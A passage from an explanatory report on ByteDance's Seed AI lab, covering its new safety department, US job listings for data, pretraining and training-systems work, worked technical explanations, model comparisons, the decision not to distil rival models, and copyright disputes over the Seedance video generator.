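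Seed promised the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). It also promised to seek independent testing and work with universities. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* reported a similar commitment to outside evaluators in the internal email.

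The Paper called Seed the first frontier AI laboratory in China with a separate safety and alignment department. Other Chinese developers had mostly placed this work within company-wide compliance. A developer without a separate department could still do more safety research than Seed.

The department's authority matters more than its place on the organization chart. 郑 notes that ByteDance has not disclosed whether the team takes part in decisions to release a model, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. Without such powers, the team could find a serious problem and ByteDance could still release the model. Anthropic's policy, by comparison, requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches specific levels of capability.

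In August 2026, ByteDance reportedly formed a department for AI data and safety (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026). That department is alongside Seed in the company's structure, whereas Alignment & Preparedness is part of Seed.

Two months after the launch, the department does not seem to have published any safety rules, test results or outside evaluations, and ByteDance has not announced that it filled the ten posts. Two months is a short time to hire researchers and finish a study. Yan Lin, the head of safety, was not among the nine people Liang listed in December, so Yan probably still reports to Wu or another of the nine.

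## The language-model jobs: data, training and computing systems

Of the 33 listings in the sample, 23 are for people who produce data for language models, research the models or build the computing systems that train them. Together, these hires would work on nearly every step from finding a weakness in a model to training a better one.

### How Seed Global Data fills a gap

The Los Angeles openings for people to produce "international data" are on the Seed Global Data team. Two more of the team's listings, from about October 2025, are more detailed, but the surviving copies don't show a city, so those jobs may have been elsewhere.

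The work starts with a test, which might show, for example, that a cooking chatbot gets 94% of questions right when recipes use grams but only 71% when the same recipes use American cups and ounces. A single average could hide the difference, so someone has to sort the wrong answers by type. In a listing for a safety-data analyst, ByteDance describes this as looking for "failure modes, behavioral gaps, and underrepresented cases".

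The analyst can then pay people who cook with cups and ounces to write the missing questions and worked answers, following detailed instructions. Alternatively, the analyst can synthesise the data from fewer examples, perhaps by taking 20 good ones and having a model write 100 variants of each, with different dishes, quantities and wording.

Many of those 2,000 variants will be bad. A program can recalculate the amounts and throw out, say, 300 with wrong answers, and another can remove 500 that are nearly identical to others. A reviewer then reads 100 of the remaining 1,200. If four have faults, about 50 of the 1,200 probably do, and the team has to decide whether that is good enough.

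Engineers use the remaining data for post-training, either as answers for the model to imitate (*supervised fine-tuning*) or as tasks for reinforcement learning. They hold back some questions to test the new model on examples it has never seen. They also repeat the test in grams, because training on new data can make a model worse at things it already did well.

The safety-data analyst would do this for text, images and audio. ByteDance requires excellent English and Mandarin because the analyst works with colleagues in both languages. It prefers degrees in AI, political science, journalism, international relations or regional studies.

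ByteDance gives no reason for this mixture, but an obvious one is that some judgments are hard to automate. A program can check how many grams of flour are in a cup, but it can't reliably decide whether a sentence about an ethnic group is reporting, satire or harassment, because that depends on who wrote it, where and about what. Someone with a background in politics or journalism may be better than an engineer at writing rules for such cases.

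The job may involve reading or watching hate speech, violence and material about self-harm. ByteDance does not say whether "safety" here also covers political subjects that Chinese law restricts. The preferred degrees give reason to ask, but would be just as useful for handling false claims about an American election.

For the other job, ByteDance wanted someone with at least three years' experience as a product manager who understands the risks of AI agents. This person would work with the technical teams to find gaps, help fix them through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and revise the tests to better match real use. ByteDance discouraged applicants who find "reading papers and books to be tedious". Both listings mention coding datasets even though all the duties concern safety, so ByteDance probably adapted them from its advertisement for a coding analyst.

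Seed's own models now do some of this work. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) describes using Seed2.1 as an agent to build tests, diagnose weaknesses and synthesise fine-tuning data, in tasks that can last from hours to dozens of days. These tasks are similar to the duties in the Seed Global Data listings. ByteDance gives no figure for the work saved, and people still have to decide what a good answer is.

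### What a pretraining researcher changes

Pretraining needs far more data than any team of analysts could write. ByteDance advertised for a pretraining researcher in San Jose on 6 January 2026, six weeks before Bloomberg's report. The quantity that such a researcher tries to reduce is the average error over all the tokens in the training data, or *loss*:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

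The sum runs over all N tokens. The token at position t is xₜ, θ stands for the model's parameters, and p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. If the model assigned every correct token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

In practice the loss falls slowly. A drop from 2.0 to 1.9 means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model assigns to the right token rises from about 13.5% to 15%. That gain is small for one token, but the model makes it across trillions of tokens, and the last improvements often come from rare facts and difficult reasoning.

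Researchers usually keep the formula the same and change other parts of the model or its training. They may add more computer code to the data, show the model the best documents several times, alter how its layers connect or adjust how far each update moves the parameters. In the San Jose listing, ByteDance asks for people who can find such ideas and apply them "across models of different scales".

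Scale matters because testing every idea on the largest model would take too much compute. Suppose a new data mixture lowers the loss by 0.05 in a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.03 in one with 4 billion and 0.01 in one with 16 billion. The gain shrinks as the model grows and would probably vanish at a trillion parameters. An idea that lowers the loss by 0.02 at all three sizes is more promising, even though it helps less in the smallest model.

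In most language models, each layer adds its result to a single running stream of numbers. Seed's Hyper-Connections, from late 2024, uses several parallel streams, so more information can pass from layer to layer. Zhu Wenjia, Seed's first head, said in a speech in early December 2026 that it made training converge 1.8 times as fast in one type of model, and that DeepSeek developed the idea further for its V4 model (speech text in 王, 2026, *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*).

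Zhu also said that the pretraining loss of Seed's internal models had fallen quite fast in 2026. He gave no numbers, and they would be hard to compare with another company's because the loss depends on the text used for testing and on how a developer splits it into tokens.

### From preferences to reinforcement learning

The boundaries between the jobs are loose. The San Jose pretraining job also includes instruction tuning and preference alignment, which are part of post-training. The language-model job that ByteDance kept advertising for months includes both too, along with work on reasoning, code and mathematics.

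A common method in *preference alignment* trains a scoring model on people's choices between two replies. It assumes that a person prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the replies' scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training then raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's, so choosing B would narrow A's lead or reverse it.

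Reinforcement learning then uses scores to change the chatbot. In its listing for a training-systems engineer in San Jose, ByteDance includes evaluation and repeated deployment along with the attempts and updates, but doesn't name an algorithm.

In the earlier question about scaling a recipe from four people to six, three of eight attempts reached the right answer, 450 grams, so the average score is 3/8, or 0.375. The algorithm subtracts that average from each score, giving each success +0.625 and each failure −0.375. It then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A limit on each step prevents a few attempts from changing the model too much.

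If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The most useful tasks are therefore those the current model solves only sometimes. As the model improves, people or programs must keep supplying harder ones, which is another reason for the data jobs.

Evaluation comes after the update and needs different questions. A model that had only learned to answer "450 grams" whenever a user wanted to feed six people would get the original question right. It would fail if the recipe used 320 grams for four, because the right amount would then be 480 grams.

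These steps also use computers very differently. The model makes its attempts one token at a time, and some take much longer than others. If seven attempts finish in 20 seconds and the eighth takes two minutes, a simple system leaves most of its chips idle for 100 seconds. After the update, the system has to copy the new parameters to the chips that will run the next attempts. In 2024, ByteDance released VeRL, software for managing this process. 王 reports that Zhu described it as one of the main open-source systems for reinforcement learning.

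### Splitting a model across chips

The training-systems job also requires an understanding of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, which are four ways to divide training among many chips. Very large models, such as the Seed model with more than 5 trillion parameters that is reportedly planned, need several of them at once.

During training, a chip has to store more than the parameters. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes for each one:

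- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, also called a *weight*;
- 2 bytes for its *gradient*, which shows how a small change in the parameter would affect the loss;
- 12 bytes for the optimiser, the algorithm that makes the updates. It keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages based on past gradients, at 4 bytes each.

Five trillion parameters at 16 bytes each take up 80 terabytes, so the model would need at least 417 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. This minimum assumes that every chip is completely full and that nothing is stored twice. It also leaves no room for the intermediate results of the calculations, which can take up a great deal of memory.

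ByteDance has not published how many bytes it uses per parameter. At 8 bytes, the same model would need 40 terabytes of memory and about 210 chips. Zhu said that Seed was working on training with lower numerical precision, which can save memory but makes rounding errors more serious.

*Tensor parallelism* splits a single calculation across several chips. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. If a table has 16,000 columns, eight chips can take 2,000 each. The chips have to combine their results in every layer, so engineers usually put them in the same server, where the connections are fastest.

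*Pipeline parallelism* splits the model by layers. In a model with 80 layers, the first group of chips might hold layers 1 to 20, the second 21 to 40, and so on. Each group passes its results to the next, so the later groups are idle at the start and the earlier ones at the end. With four groups and 12 small batches of data, each group is idle for about 3/15, or 20%, of the time. With 36 batches, the idle share falls to about 8%, but the system has to keep track of more unfinished work.

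*Expert parallelism* puts different sections of a model, called experts, on different chips. It is used for models in which many layers each contain a large set of experts. A small part of the model, the router, sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have trillions of parameters without using them all on every token, although they all still take up memory. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, that expert's chip becomes overloaded while other chips wait.

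*Data parallelism* makes several copies of the whole arrangement and gives each copy different text. The copies then average their gradients so that they all make the same update. This speeds up training but doesn't by itself reduce the memory that each copy needs.

If engineers split every part of the 5-trillion-parameter model evenly, 8 ways by tensor, 16 by pipeline and 4 by expert, one copy would use 8 × 16 × 4 = 512 chips. Each chip would hold about 156 gigabytes of the 80 terabytes and have 36 gigabytes left for intermediate results. Twenty copies would use 10,240 chips. A real design would split the model less evenly, and some systems save memory by dividing the optimiser's numbers among the copies.

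At that size, breakdowns are routine. If each chip failed once in five years on average, 10,240 chips would have five or six failures a day. Engineers regularly save the state of the training run so that they don't lose weeks of work to one failure. For this model, each saved state could take about 70 terabytes, not counting the gradients, which don't need to be kept. These failures are why "fault-tolerant infrastructure" appears in the San Jose listing, and why ByteDance also advertised in Seattle for an engineer to keep training systems reliable.

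ByteDance has been building such systems for some time. Zhu said that MegaScale, its 2023 system, used more than 55% of the chips' theoretical computing capacity for the model's own calculations, at least 1.3 times as much as the main open-source systems of the time. The rest is lost to communication, waiting and other overheads. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, raising the share from 50% to 55% is like adding 1,000 chips, so a few good systems engineers can be worth a lot to a company with a limited supply of chips.

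### The model of 5 or 10 trillion parameters

The size of the planned model is uncertain. LatePost reported more than 5 trillion parameters on 6 August 2026, and the Financial Times reported as many as 10 trillion the next day. 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) gives both figures, but its headline misprints 10 trillion as 1 billion. At 10 trillion parameters, the memory in the example above would double to 160 terabytes.

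Even the smaller model would be larger than any a Chinese developer had released by then, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to 智东西, 5 trillion parameters is close to the size of Anthropic's Fable 5, and 10 trillion is more than Mythos 5's roughly 8 trillion.

Xiang Liang, who then led Seed's foundation-model work, reportedly ran the project with Shen Ke, the head of pretraining data for language models. Two weeks later, TechNode described the model as an early plan under discussion, which ByteDance had not announced. But one of the Financial Times's sources said that pretraining was already under way and would take three to six months, and that the model's final size was still undecided.

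Developers normally fix a model's size before the main training run, because it determines how they arrange the chips. If the size was still undecided in August, Seed may have been running trials or training several candidates, which would make both descriptions accurate, but this is a guess. In November, 第一财经's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026) still cited foreign media reports that a model of up to 10 trillion parameters was in pretraining.

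### Why ByteDance needs more data

A larger model is of little use without more training data, and data was the bottleneck that Zhang Yiming stressed to the AI staff in November. His date for matching OpenAI and Anthropic was 2029 or 2030 "at the earliest", according to 第一财经, and it also depends on how fast the American companies improve.

Reports differ on how far Seed trails the leading AI companies in data. *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争，但追平前沿最早要到 2029 年* (杨, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Zhang described Seed's datasets as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leaders'. Three weeks later, Zhu said only that the leaders had several times as much data as Chinese companies. He put the leaders' pretraining data at close to 200 trillion tokens, which he called an industry estimate.

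Zhu's version is more plausible. If the leaders have 200 trillion tokens, a gap of even two orders of magnitude would leave Seed with about 2 trillion, as many as Meta used to train Llama 2 in 2023. Zhang may have been speaking loosely or about a particular kind of data, or someone may have changed the wording when passing it on.

ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, is short of data for training language models. Its apps record huge numbers of views, swipes and purchases, but these are mainly useful for predicting what someone will watch next. A language model needs text that contains knowledge and reasoning. ByteDance has therefore moved from relying on its own data and basic labelling to buying data on a large scale, according to Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026). The article estimates the world's public text at about 300 trillion tokens and describes it as nearly used up.

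ByteDance also changed who is responsible for data. Its company-level AI data and safety department, created in August 2026, supplies ByteDance's models with text, images and other data, according to 字母榜's *字节AI数据部门“升咖”，但还是没有交给科学家* (2026). Z Finance reports that the department's head is Wang Yinglei, who used to run live streaming and platform responsibility at TikTok. Li Chenggang runs Seed's new pretraining data department. It isn't clear where Seed Global Data fits in this structure, or whether its American staff have moved.

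Synthetic data can fill part of the gap, but it is expensive. Zhu suggested that at least half of the leaders' 200 trillion tokens might be synthetic, and that producing 100 trillion usable tokens might mean generating 1,000 trillion and discarding 90% of them. Seed has used synthetic data in pretraining since at least 2025. VentureBeat reported that the open model Seed-OSS-36B included a base version trained with it.

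The American jobs could help most with material that is hard to find or judge from China. 杨 argues that ByteDance has plenty of Chinese content but faces physical and copyright barriers to getting good multilingual text from around the world. A few analysts in Los Angeles can find suppliers, set standards and check quality. They are too few to write trillions of tokens, but in post-training a few thousand excellent examples can make a visible difference.

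### The decision not to distil

Seed could catch up faster through distillation, which means training its models on a stronger model's answers and, if possible, the written reasoning behind them. In July 2026, Zhang told Seed's staff that they would not rely on distillation, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026).

Zhang mainly objected that distillation copies existing abilities, so a company can approach its rivals but will struggle to overtake them. 智东西 reported that he was prepared to fall behind other Chinese developers for a while. His argument is a reasonable warning about habits but too strong as a technical claim. A model can start with another model's answers and then surpass them through reinforcement learning, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

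Zhu made two further arguments in December, at the award ceremony for a ByteDance scholarship. He expects distillation to become less valuable because models' reasoning will become harder to read. More of it may take place in internal calculations that never appear as text, and the reasoning that a developer can still collect may be strange. That would make a model's reasoning harder to copy, but its final answers would still be available, and they are also useful training data.

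His other argument, that distillation can hide which pretraining data is better, is stronger. Suppose a team pretrains two models, the second on much better data. After post-training on Seed's own examples, the first scores 40 on a test and the second 50, so the team knows which data to use next time. If it also adds several trillion tokens of excellent distilled data, both may score 70. The product improves at once, but the team loses the evidence it needed to improve its pretraining.

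The team could test both models before adding the distilled data, but some abilities are hard to measure at that stage because a pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions. A company that wants a better chatbot this year could sensibly accept the loss of information. ByteDance has more reason to care about it, since it wants to train much larger models over several years and has the money to wait.

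The decision makes the data jobs more important because, without distillation, Seed has to buy or commission more of its training examples, or generate them with its own weaker models. The decision may also be difficult to enforce. A contractor paid to write 50 worked solutions might copy them from a rival's chatbot, and the text alone often won't prove it. ByteDance does not seem to have explained publicly how it checks what it buys.

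### How Seed's language models compare

Seed's newest numbered language model appears to be Seed2.1, which ByteDance released on 23 June 2026. It came in Pro and Turbo versions, alongside an update to another model, Seed-Evolving (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). Seed2.1's predecessor, Seed2.0, came out just before Bloomberg reported on the jobs. ByteDance claimed that Seed2.0 performed about as well as the leading models at roughly a tenth of the price per token (TechNode, 2026).

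*Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), the technical report for this series, covers the older model, Seed2.0, although it appeared as a paper a week after Seed2.1 was released. It describes choosing tests based on what users need, then working on rare knowledge and complicated instructions. Seed2.1 does not seem to have its own technical report yet.

Some of the best independent evidence comes from Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* reports that Seed2.0 ranked sixth for text and third for vision on 16 February 2026. A preview of Seed2.1 later ranked eighth, with 1,539 points, for building the visible parts of websites and apps. A 100-point lead on Arena's scale means that users would choose the higher model about 64% of the time, excluding ties. The text and website rankings measure different skills, so eighth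 place isn't a decline from sixth.

Users also vote for style, so a clear, attractive answer may win even if it contains a mistake they don't notice. Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem, and ByteDance Seed reports that Seed2.1 Pro got the highest score on GDPVal, which tests real work tasks. But ByteDance chose which results to publish and designed several of the other tests itself. It also acknowledged that the model could still improve on the hardest open-ended tasks and research problems.

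Seed2.1 did less well on a broader index from Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. In the version published on 27 October, four months after Seed2.1's release, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50, so Seed2.1 was outside the top six. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

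ByteDance's leaders have described the position similarly. According to 智东西, Liang Rubo told staff in August 2026 that Doubao's models were not outstanding at programming, and compared them with Anthropic's Claude Code. Zhu acknowledged in December that American developers had been earlier to recognise the value of giving models more computing time to reason, and that AI programming had then advanced faster than Seed expected.

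## The image and video jobs and the copyright dispute over Seedance

ByteDance's American image and video jobs are mainly in San Jose. One listing there is for doctoral students to work on "long-range" video, in which people and places have to stay consistent for longer than a few seconds. According to the listing, the Seed Vision team builds models that generate images and videos and give users close control over the result. Another listing, *Student Researcher, Seed Vision*, is for a doctoral student starting in 2026 to work on *world models*, which predict how a scene will change, for example when someone pushes a cup off a table.

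World models may matter more to ByteDance than films do. Tan Dai of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, called films and short dramas a small use of AI video and described Seedance as a basis for world models, according to Caixin's *字节跳动将发布Seedance 2.5 增强生成时长和分辨率* (2026).

ByteDance had advertised similar jobs before. *Research Scientist Graduate (Foundation Model, Generative AI)*, a San Jose job for new PhD graduates starting in 2025, covers images, video and 3D objects but focuses mainly on video. ByteDance also sought an experienced researcher with skills in computer vision, machine learning and Python for *Research Scientist- Foundation Model, Video Generation*. It preferred applicants with papers at leading conferences for a job with the same title in Seattle.

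### How noise becomes a video

Seedance is a *diffusion model*, which generates images or video by removing noise step by step. ByteDance has not disclosed the architecture, size or training data of Seedance 2.0, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Seed gave much more detail about the first version in its technical report, *Seedance 1.0* (2025).

Suppose a user wants a five-second clip of a cook tossing noodles in a wok. At 24 frames per second and 864 by 480 pixels, the clip has 121 frames, including the initial frame, and about 150 million colour values. That is too much to process directly, so Seed trains a network to compress video. The network divides the frames into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. It encodes each block of the first frame, and each block across every four frames after that, as one position holding 48 numbers. This reduces the clip to 50,220 positions, or about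 2.4 million numbers, which a decoder turns back into pixels. The network treats a still image as a one-frame video, so the model can learn from both.

During training, the computer mixes a compressed real clip, x₀, with random noise, ε. If t is the share of noise, from 0 to 1, the mixture is xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a caption, c, and predicts the direction from the clean clip to the noise. Seed calls its method flow matching with velocity prediction, and the usual form of its training target is to minimise:

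L(θ) = E ‖ v(xₜ, t, c; θ) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

Here v is the network's prediction, θ is the set of the network's parameters, and E is the average over many clips, noise samples and values of t.

If one number in the compressed clip is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, then at t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.5. The right prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. A prediction of −1.0 would give a squared error of 0.04.

There is no clean clip when the model generates a new video. Pure noise is compatible with countless kitchens, and the network's first prediction points towards a blurry average of them. It therefore removes a little noise and predicts again from the slightly clearer result. The user's noodles would go through these steps:

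1. A language model rewrites "a cook tosses noodles in a wok" as a long description of the movement, the kitchen, the lighting and the camera. Seed does this because it trained the video model on detailed captions. It built the rewriting model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.
2. Another language model converts the description into numbers, and the system fills the 50,220 positions with random noise.
3. The main network removes the noise over several steps. Some of its layers compare positions within a frame and use the text, which helps to put the noodles in the wok. Others compare frames, which helps to keep it the same wok throughout.
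4. A second diffusion model, the refiner, adds detail and raises the resolution from 480p to 720p or 1080p.
5. The decoder produces the finished pixels.

Starting at 480p saves a lot of computing. A 1080p clip has about five times as many positions, so comparing each position with every other would take about 25 times as much work.

Seed made the whole process more than ten times faster, partly by training a version of the model that needs fewer steps. Making a five-second 1080p clip then took 41.4 seconds on an Nvidia L20 chip. Training the version with fewer steps is also a form of distillation, but Seed was copying its own model rather than a rival's.

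Post-training uses people's preferences, as it does for chatbots. People pick the best and worst clips for one quality, such as motion, and Seed trains three scoring models on their choices. One scores how well the video matches the text and how stable its structure is, another scores motion, and the third scores the beauty of selected frames. The third model's design comes from Seedream, Seed's image generator. The calculation that produces a clip is continuous, so Seed can directly calculate which small changes to the video model's parameters would raise the scores. Its researchers found this method more effective than three common alternatives.

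Seedance 2.0 generates sound and pictures together. A user can supply text, nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, and get 4 to 15 seconds of video at 480p or 720p. These references help a user keep the same cook in several scenes, for example, but they also let a user upload a picture of a character that belongs to a film studio.

### Seed's tests of Seedance 2.0

ByteDance developed its own test, SeedVideoBench 2.0, with experts from the media industry. Automated tools measure qualities such as stability of motion, and experts judge more subjective ones, such as beauty, without knowing which model made a clip. Scores run from 1 to 5, and ByteDance counts 3 or more as usable. The technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), gives these results for videos made from text alone:

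| Model | Developer | Motion | Following the prompt | Audio quality | Clips with usable motion |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 3.75 | 3.43 | 3.63 | 98% |
| Kling 3.0 | Kuaishou | 3.10 | 2.78 | 2.74 | 83% |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | 2.73 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 67% |
| Sora 2 Pro | OpenAI | 2.69 | 2.81 | 2.76 | 65% |
| Seedance 1.5 | ByteDance | 2.39 | 2.59 | 2.88 | 47% |

Seedance 2.0 is a large improvement over Seedance 1.5, but the standard for "usable" is low. Only 67% of its clips scored 4 or more for motion, and 51% scored that high for following the prompt. ByteDance also lists remaining faults, including distorted shapes, noisy audio and lips that don't match the words when several people speak.

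The percentages in the video results are consistent with totals of 326 clips for Seedance 2.0, 315 for Sora 2 Pro and 289 for Veo 3.1. The American models may have fewer clips because their companies' filters refused some prompts, in which case the models were not tested on quite the same prompts. The scores for the 30 kinds of video are also less certain than the overall averages, since some appear to come from only seven clips.

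Users' votes on Arena are a useful check on ByteDance's own test. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 had 1,450 points for text-to-video and the best version of Veo 3.1 had 1,371, a gap that means users would prefer Seedance about 61% of the time. For videos that start from an image, Seedance led by only 29 points, which means users would prefer it about 54% of the time. Both Seedance scores were preliminary, but they support ByteDance's claim that the model was among the best.

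### The letters from Hollywood

The quality of the videos also led to the copyright dispute. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026 through Doubao and Dreamina, its image and video service, according to Screen Daily. Some people had access earlier. The film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted a clip the day before the launch and wrote that it took a two-line prompt, according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026).

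A realistic AI-generated video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt set off the backlash, according to ArcaMax. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American works without permission "on a massive scale" and demanded that it stop. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also objected to the use of its members' voices and likenesses, SpaceDaily reported.

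Disney and Paramount Skydance sent cease-and-desist letters within days. In a statement that Bloomberg quoted in its report on the jobs, ByteDance promised stronger safeguards to stop users from using intellectual property and likenesses without permission.

On 20 February, the day after Bloomberg's report, the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony had already sent letters. The MPA wanted more than a promise, and gave ByteDance until 27 February to explain in writing what it had done.

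### Training on films and producing lookalikes

The dispute involves two separate legal questions: whether ByteDance could lawfully copy films and other videos to train a model, and who is responsible when the model makes a video that looks like somebody else's work.

A convincing lookalike of a character is evidence that a model was trained on the character's films, but it isn't proof. Suppose a studio owns a cartoon fox with a green coat and a broken ear. A model that was not trained on the fox's films could still produce a perfect copy if a user uploaded a picture of the fox. A different model could be trained on every film with the fox in it, while a filter blocks every request for the fox. The studio would then have a possible complaint about training but no lookalike to show a court.

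Warner Bros. argued that ByteDance had deliberately trained Seedance on the studio's material, according to ArcaMax. The studios' best argument is that ByteDance took valuable works without paying and used them to build a product that competes with their owners. Seedance easily produced famous characters, which supports the claim that it had trained on them.

ByteDance does not seem to have disclosed which films, if any, it used to train Seedance 2.0. For the first version, Seed wrote that it favoured "ethically and legally sourced content" from public and licensed collections. "Public" is a weak assurance, because a studio still owns a film trailer that anyone can watch online. Seed also cropped frames to remove logos, watermarks and subtitles. Its technical reason was sensible, since a model trained on watermarks may learn to draw them, but the cropping could also remove signs of who owned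 a video.

In an American court, ByteDance could argue fair use, which allows some copying without permission. It would probably say that the model learns general patterns of movement and light and does not store films for people to watch. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. ByteDance could also argue that American copyright law generally doesn't cover copying done entirely abroad. Whether that argument works would depend on where ByteDance collected the data and trained the model.

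The MPA's case is stronger on lookalikes, because anyone can compare the videos with the films. In its letter, the MPA listed videos that closely copied its members' characters. American copyright law can protect a distinctive character, even in a new story. The MPA also argued that ByteDance had launched the service without meaningful safeguards, which makes it harder to blame only the users.

In its February statement, ByteDance emphasized the role of users, who choose the prompts and upload the references. That argument is reasonable when someone deliberately gets around a filter, but less persuasive if a two-line prompt is enough and ByteDance charges for the result. Actors' faces are a separate issue because copyright doesn't cover a person's face, and US protection for likenesses comes largely from state law.

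### From a pause to an agreement

In March, reports said ByteDance had paused Seedance 2.0's global launch because of the backlash. CapCut then began offering it abroad on 26 March, initially to some paying users, according to The Standard's *ByteDance quietly rolls out SeeDance 2.0 globally*. The Next Web (2026) listed seven markets: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

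ByteDance added visible and invisible watermarks, embedded labels that identify AI-generated content, and monitoring for violations. CapCut also blocked uploaded images with real faces or copyrighted characters. Blocking an upload can prevent a video from being made, while watermarks help people trace it afterward.

The United States was not on the first list, but CapCut soon announced that it was bringing the model there, according to No Film School's *Seedance 2.0*. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* also includes the United States among the places where paying CapCut users could get the model.

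ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. It doubled the maximum clip length to 30 seconds, and users could extend a clip several times to make a video lasting minutes. They could also supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references, and edit a few selected seconds without remaking the rest, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Allowing more references gives users more control but increases the amount of material a filter has to check.

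On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), a Reuters report, says the memorandum covers both Seedance and Seedream. ByteDance said newer versions had stronger protections, and both sides promised to keep working on safeguards. The agreement applies to models offered through TikTok, CapCut, Dreamina and the joint venture that now runs TikTok's US business, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026).

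The announced agreement mostly covers safeguards on what the models produce. It does not appear to include a payment, a licence to train on films or an admission that ByteDance had trained on them, so it seems to leave the training question unsettled. The studios got changes to a product without years in court, and ByteDance got a public statement about "constructive engagement" from Charles Rivkin, the head of the MPA.

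There is some evidence that the new filters work. The Russian games site PlayGround.ru reported in *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* that Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use the studios' property in a study. Such tests cover only the prompts researchers think of, and users keep inventing new ones.

No studio appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance by early December 2026. In October, ByteDance began letting 20 studios and directors worldwide try a 4K version of Seedance 2.5, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026). Customers can test ideas cheaply at 480p before producing the final video in 4K, according to DoNews' *Seedance2.5*. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) says the next version may follow that month, though ByteDance had not announced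 a date when the article was published.

### The YouTubers' lawsuit

YouTube creators, not Hollywood studios, have sued ByteDance Inc. over training videos. Ted Entertainment, Matt Fisher and Golfholics filed the case in a federal court in San Francisco and want to represent other creators too. They allege that ByteDance took millions of YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo, another of its video generators. The case number dates the filing to 2025, before Seedance 2.0 existed.

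In their original complaint, the creators made only one claim, under section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. For example, if a website lets people watch a video only through its own player, a program that bypasses that restriction to download the file could violate the law. The creators did not directly accuse ByteDance of copyright infringement, and they would not need to show that MagicVideo ever produced anything resembling their videos.

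In April 2026, ByteDance asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the creators had no right to bring this claim. The creators filed an amended complaint on 13 April, and ByteDance was still seeking dismissal in August, in its *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026).

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the creators' suit in early October. She found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. At this stage a judge assumes the facts in a complaint are true, so the creators still have to prove them. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names MagicVideo in its account of the ruling. The decision does not settle how ByteDance trained Seedance.

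### Whether the jobs are linked to the dispute

No source appears to show that ByteDance advertised the American jobs because of the dispute. Bloomberg's report, as reprinted in The Star, covers both, and KrASIA's *ByteDance expands hiring for US AI team* mentions them in the same short item, but neither claims that one caused the other. The dates also make a causal link unlikely, because ByteDance was already looking for a student to work on video generation in San Jose for 2025.

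The location of the jobs could still matter in a future case. If researchers collected films or trained a model on them in San Jose, ByteDance would find it harder to argue that all the copying had happened abroad. None of the listings shows that this happened.

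## The research jobs on human-like learning

Researchers hired for the Seed Edge jobs would look for new ways for models to learn. In its advertisements, ByteDance describes the goal as "models that possess human-like learning abilities, interaction capabilities, and tool-use proficiency". It isn't selling such a model or claiming to have built one.

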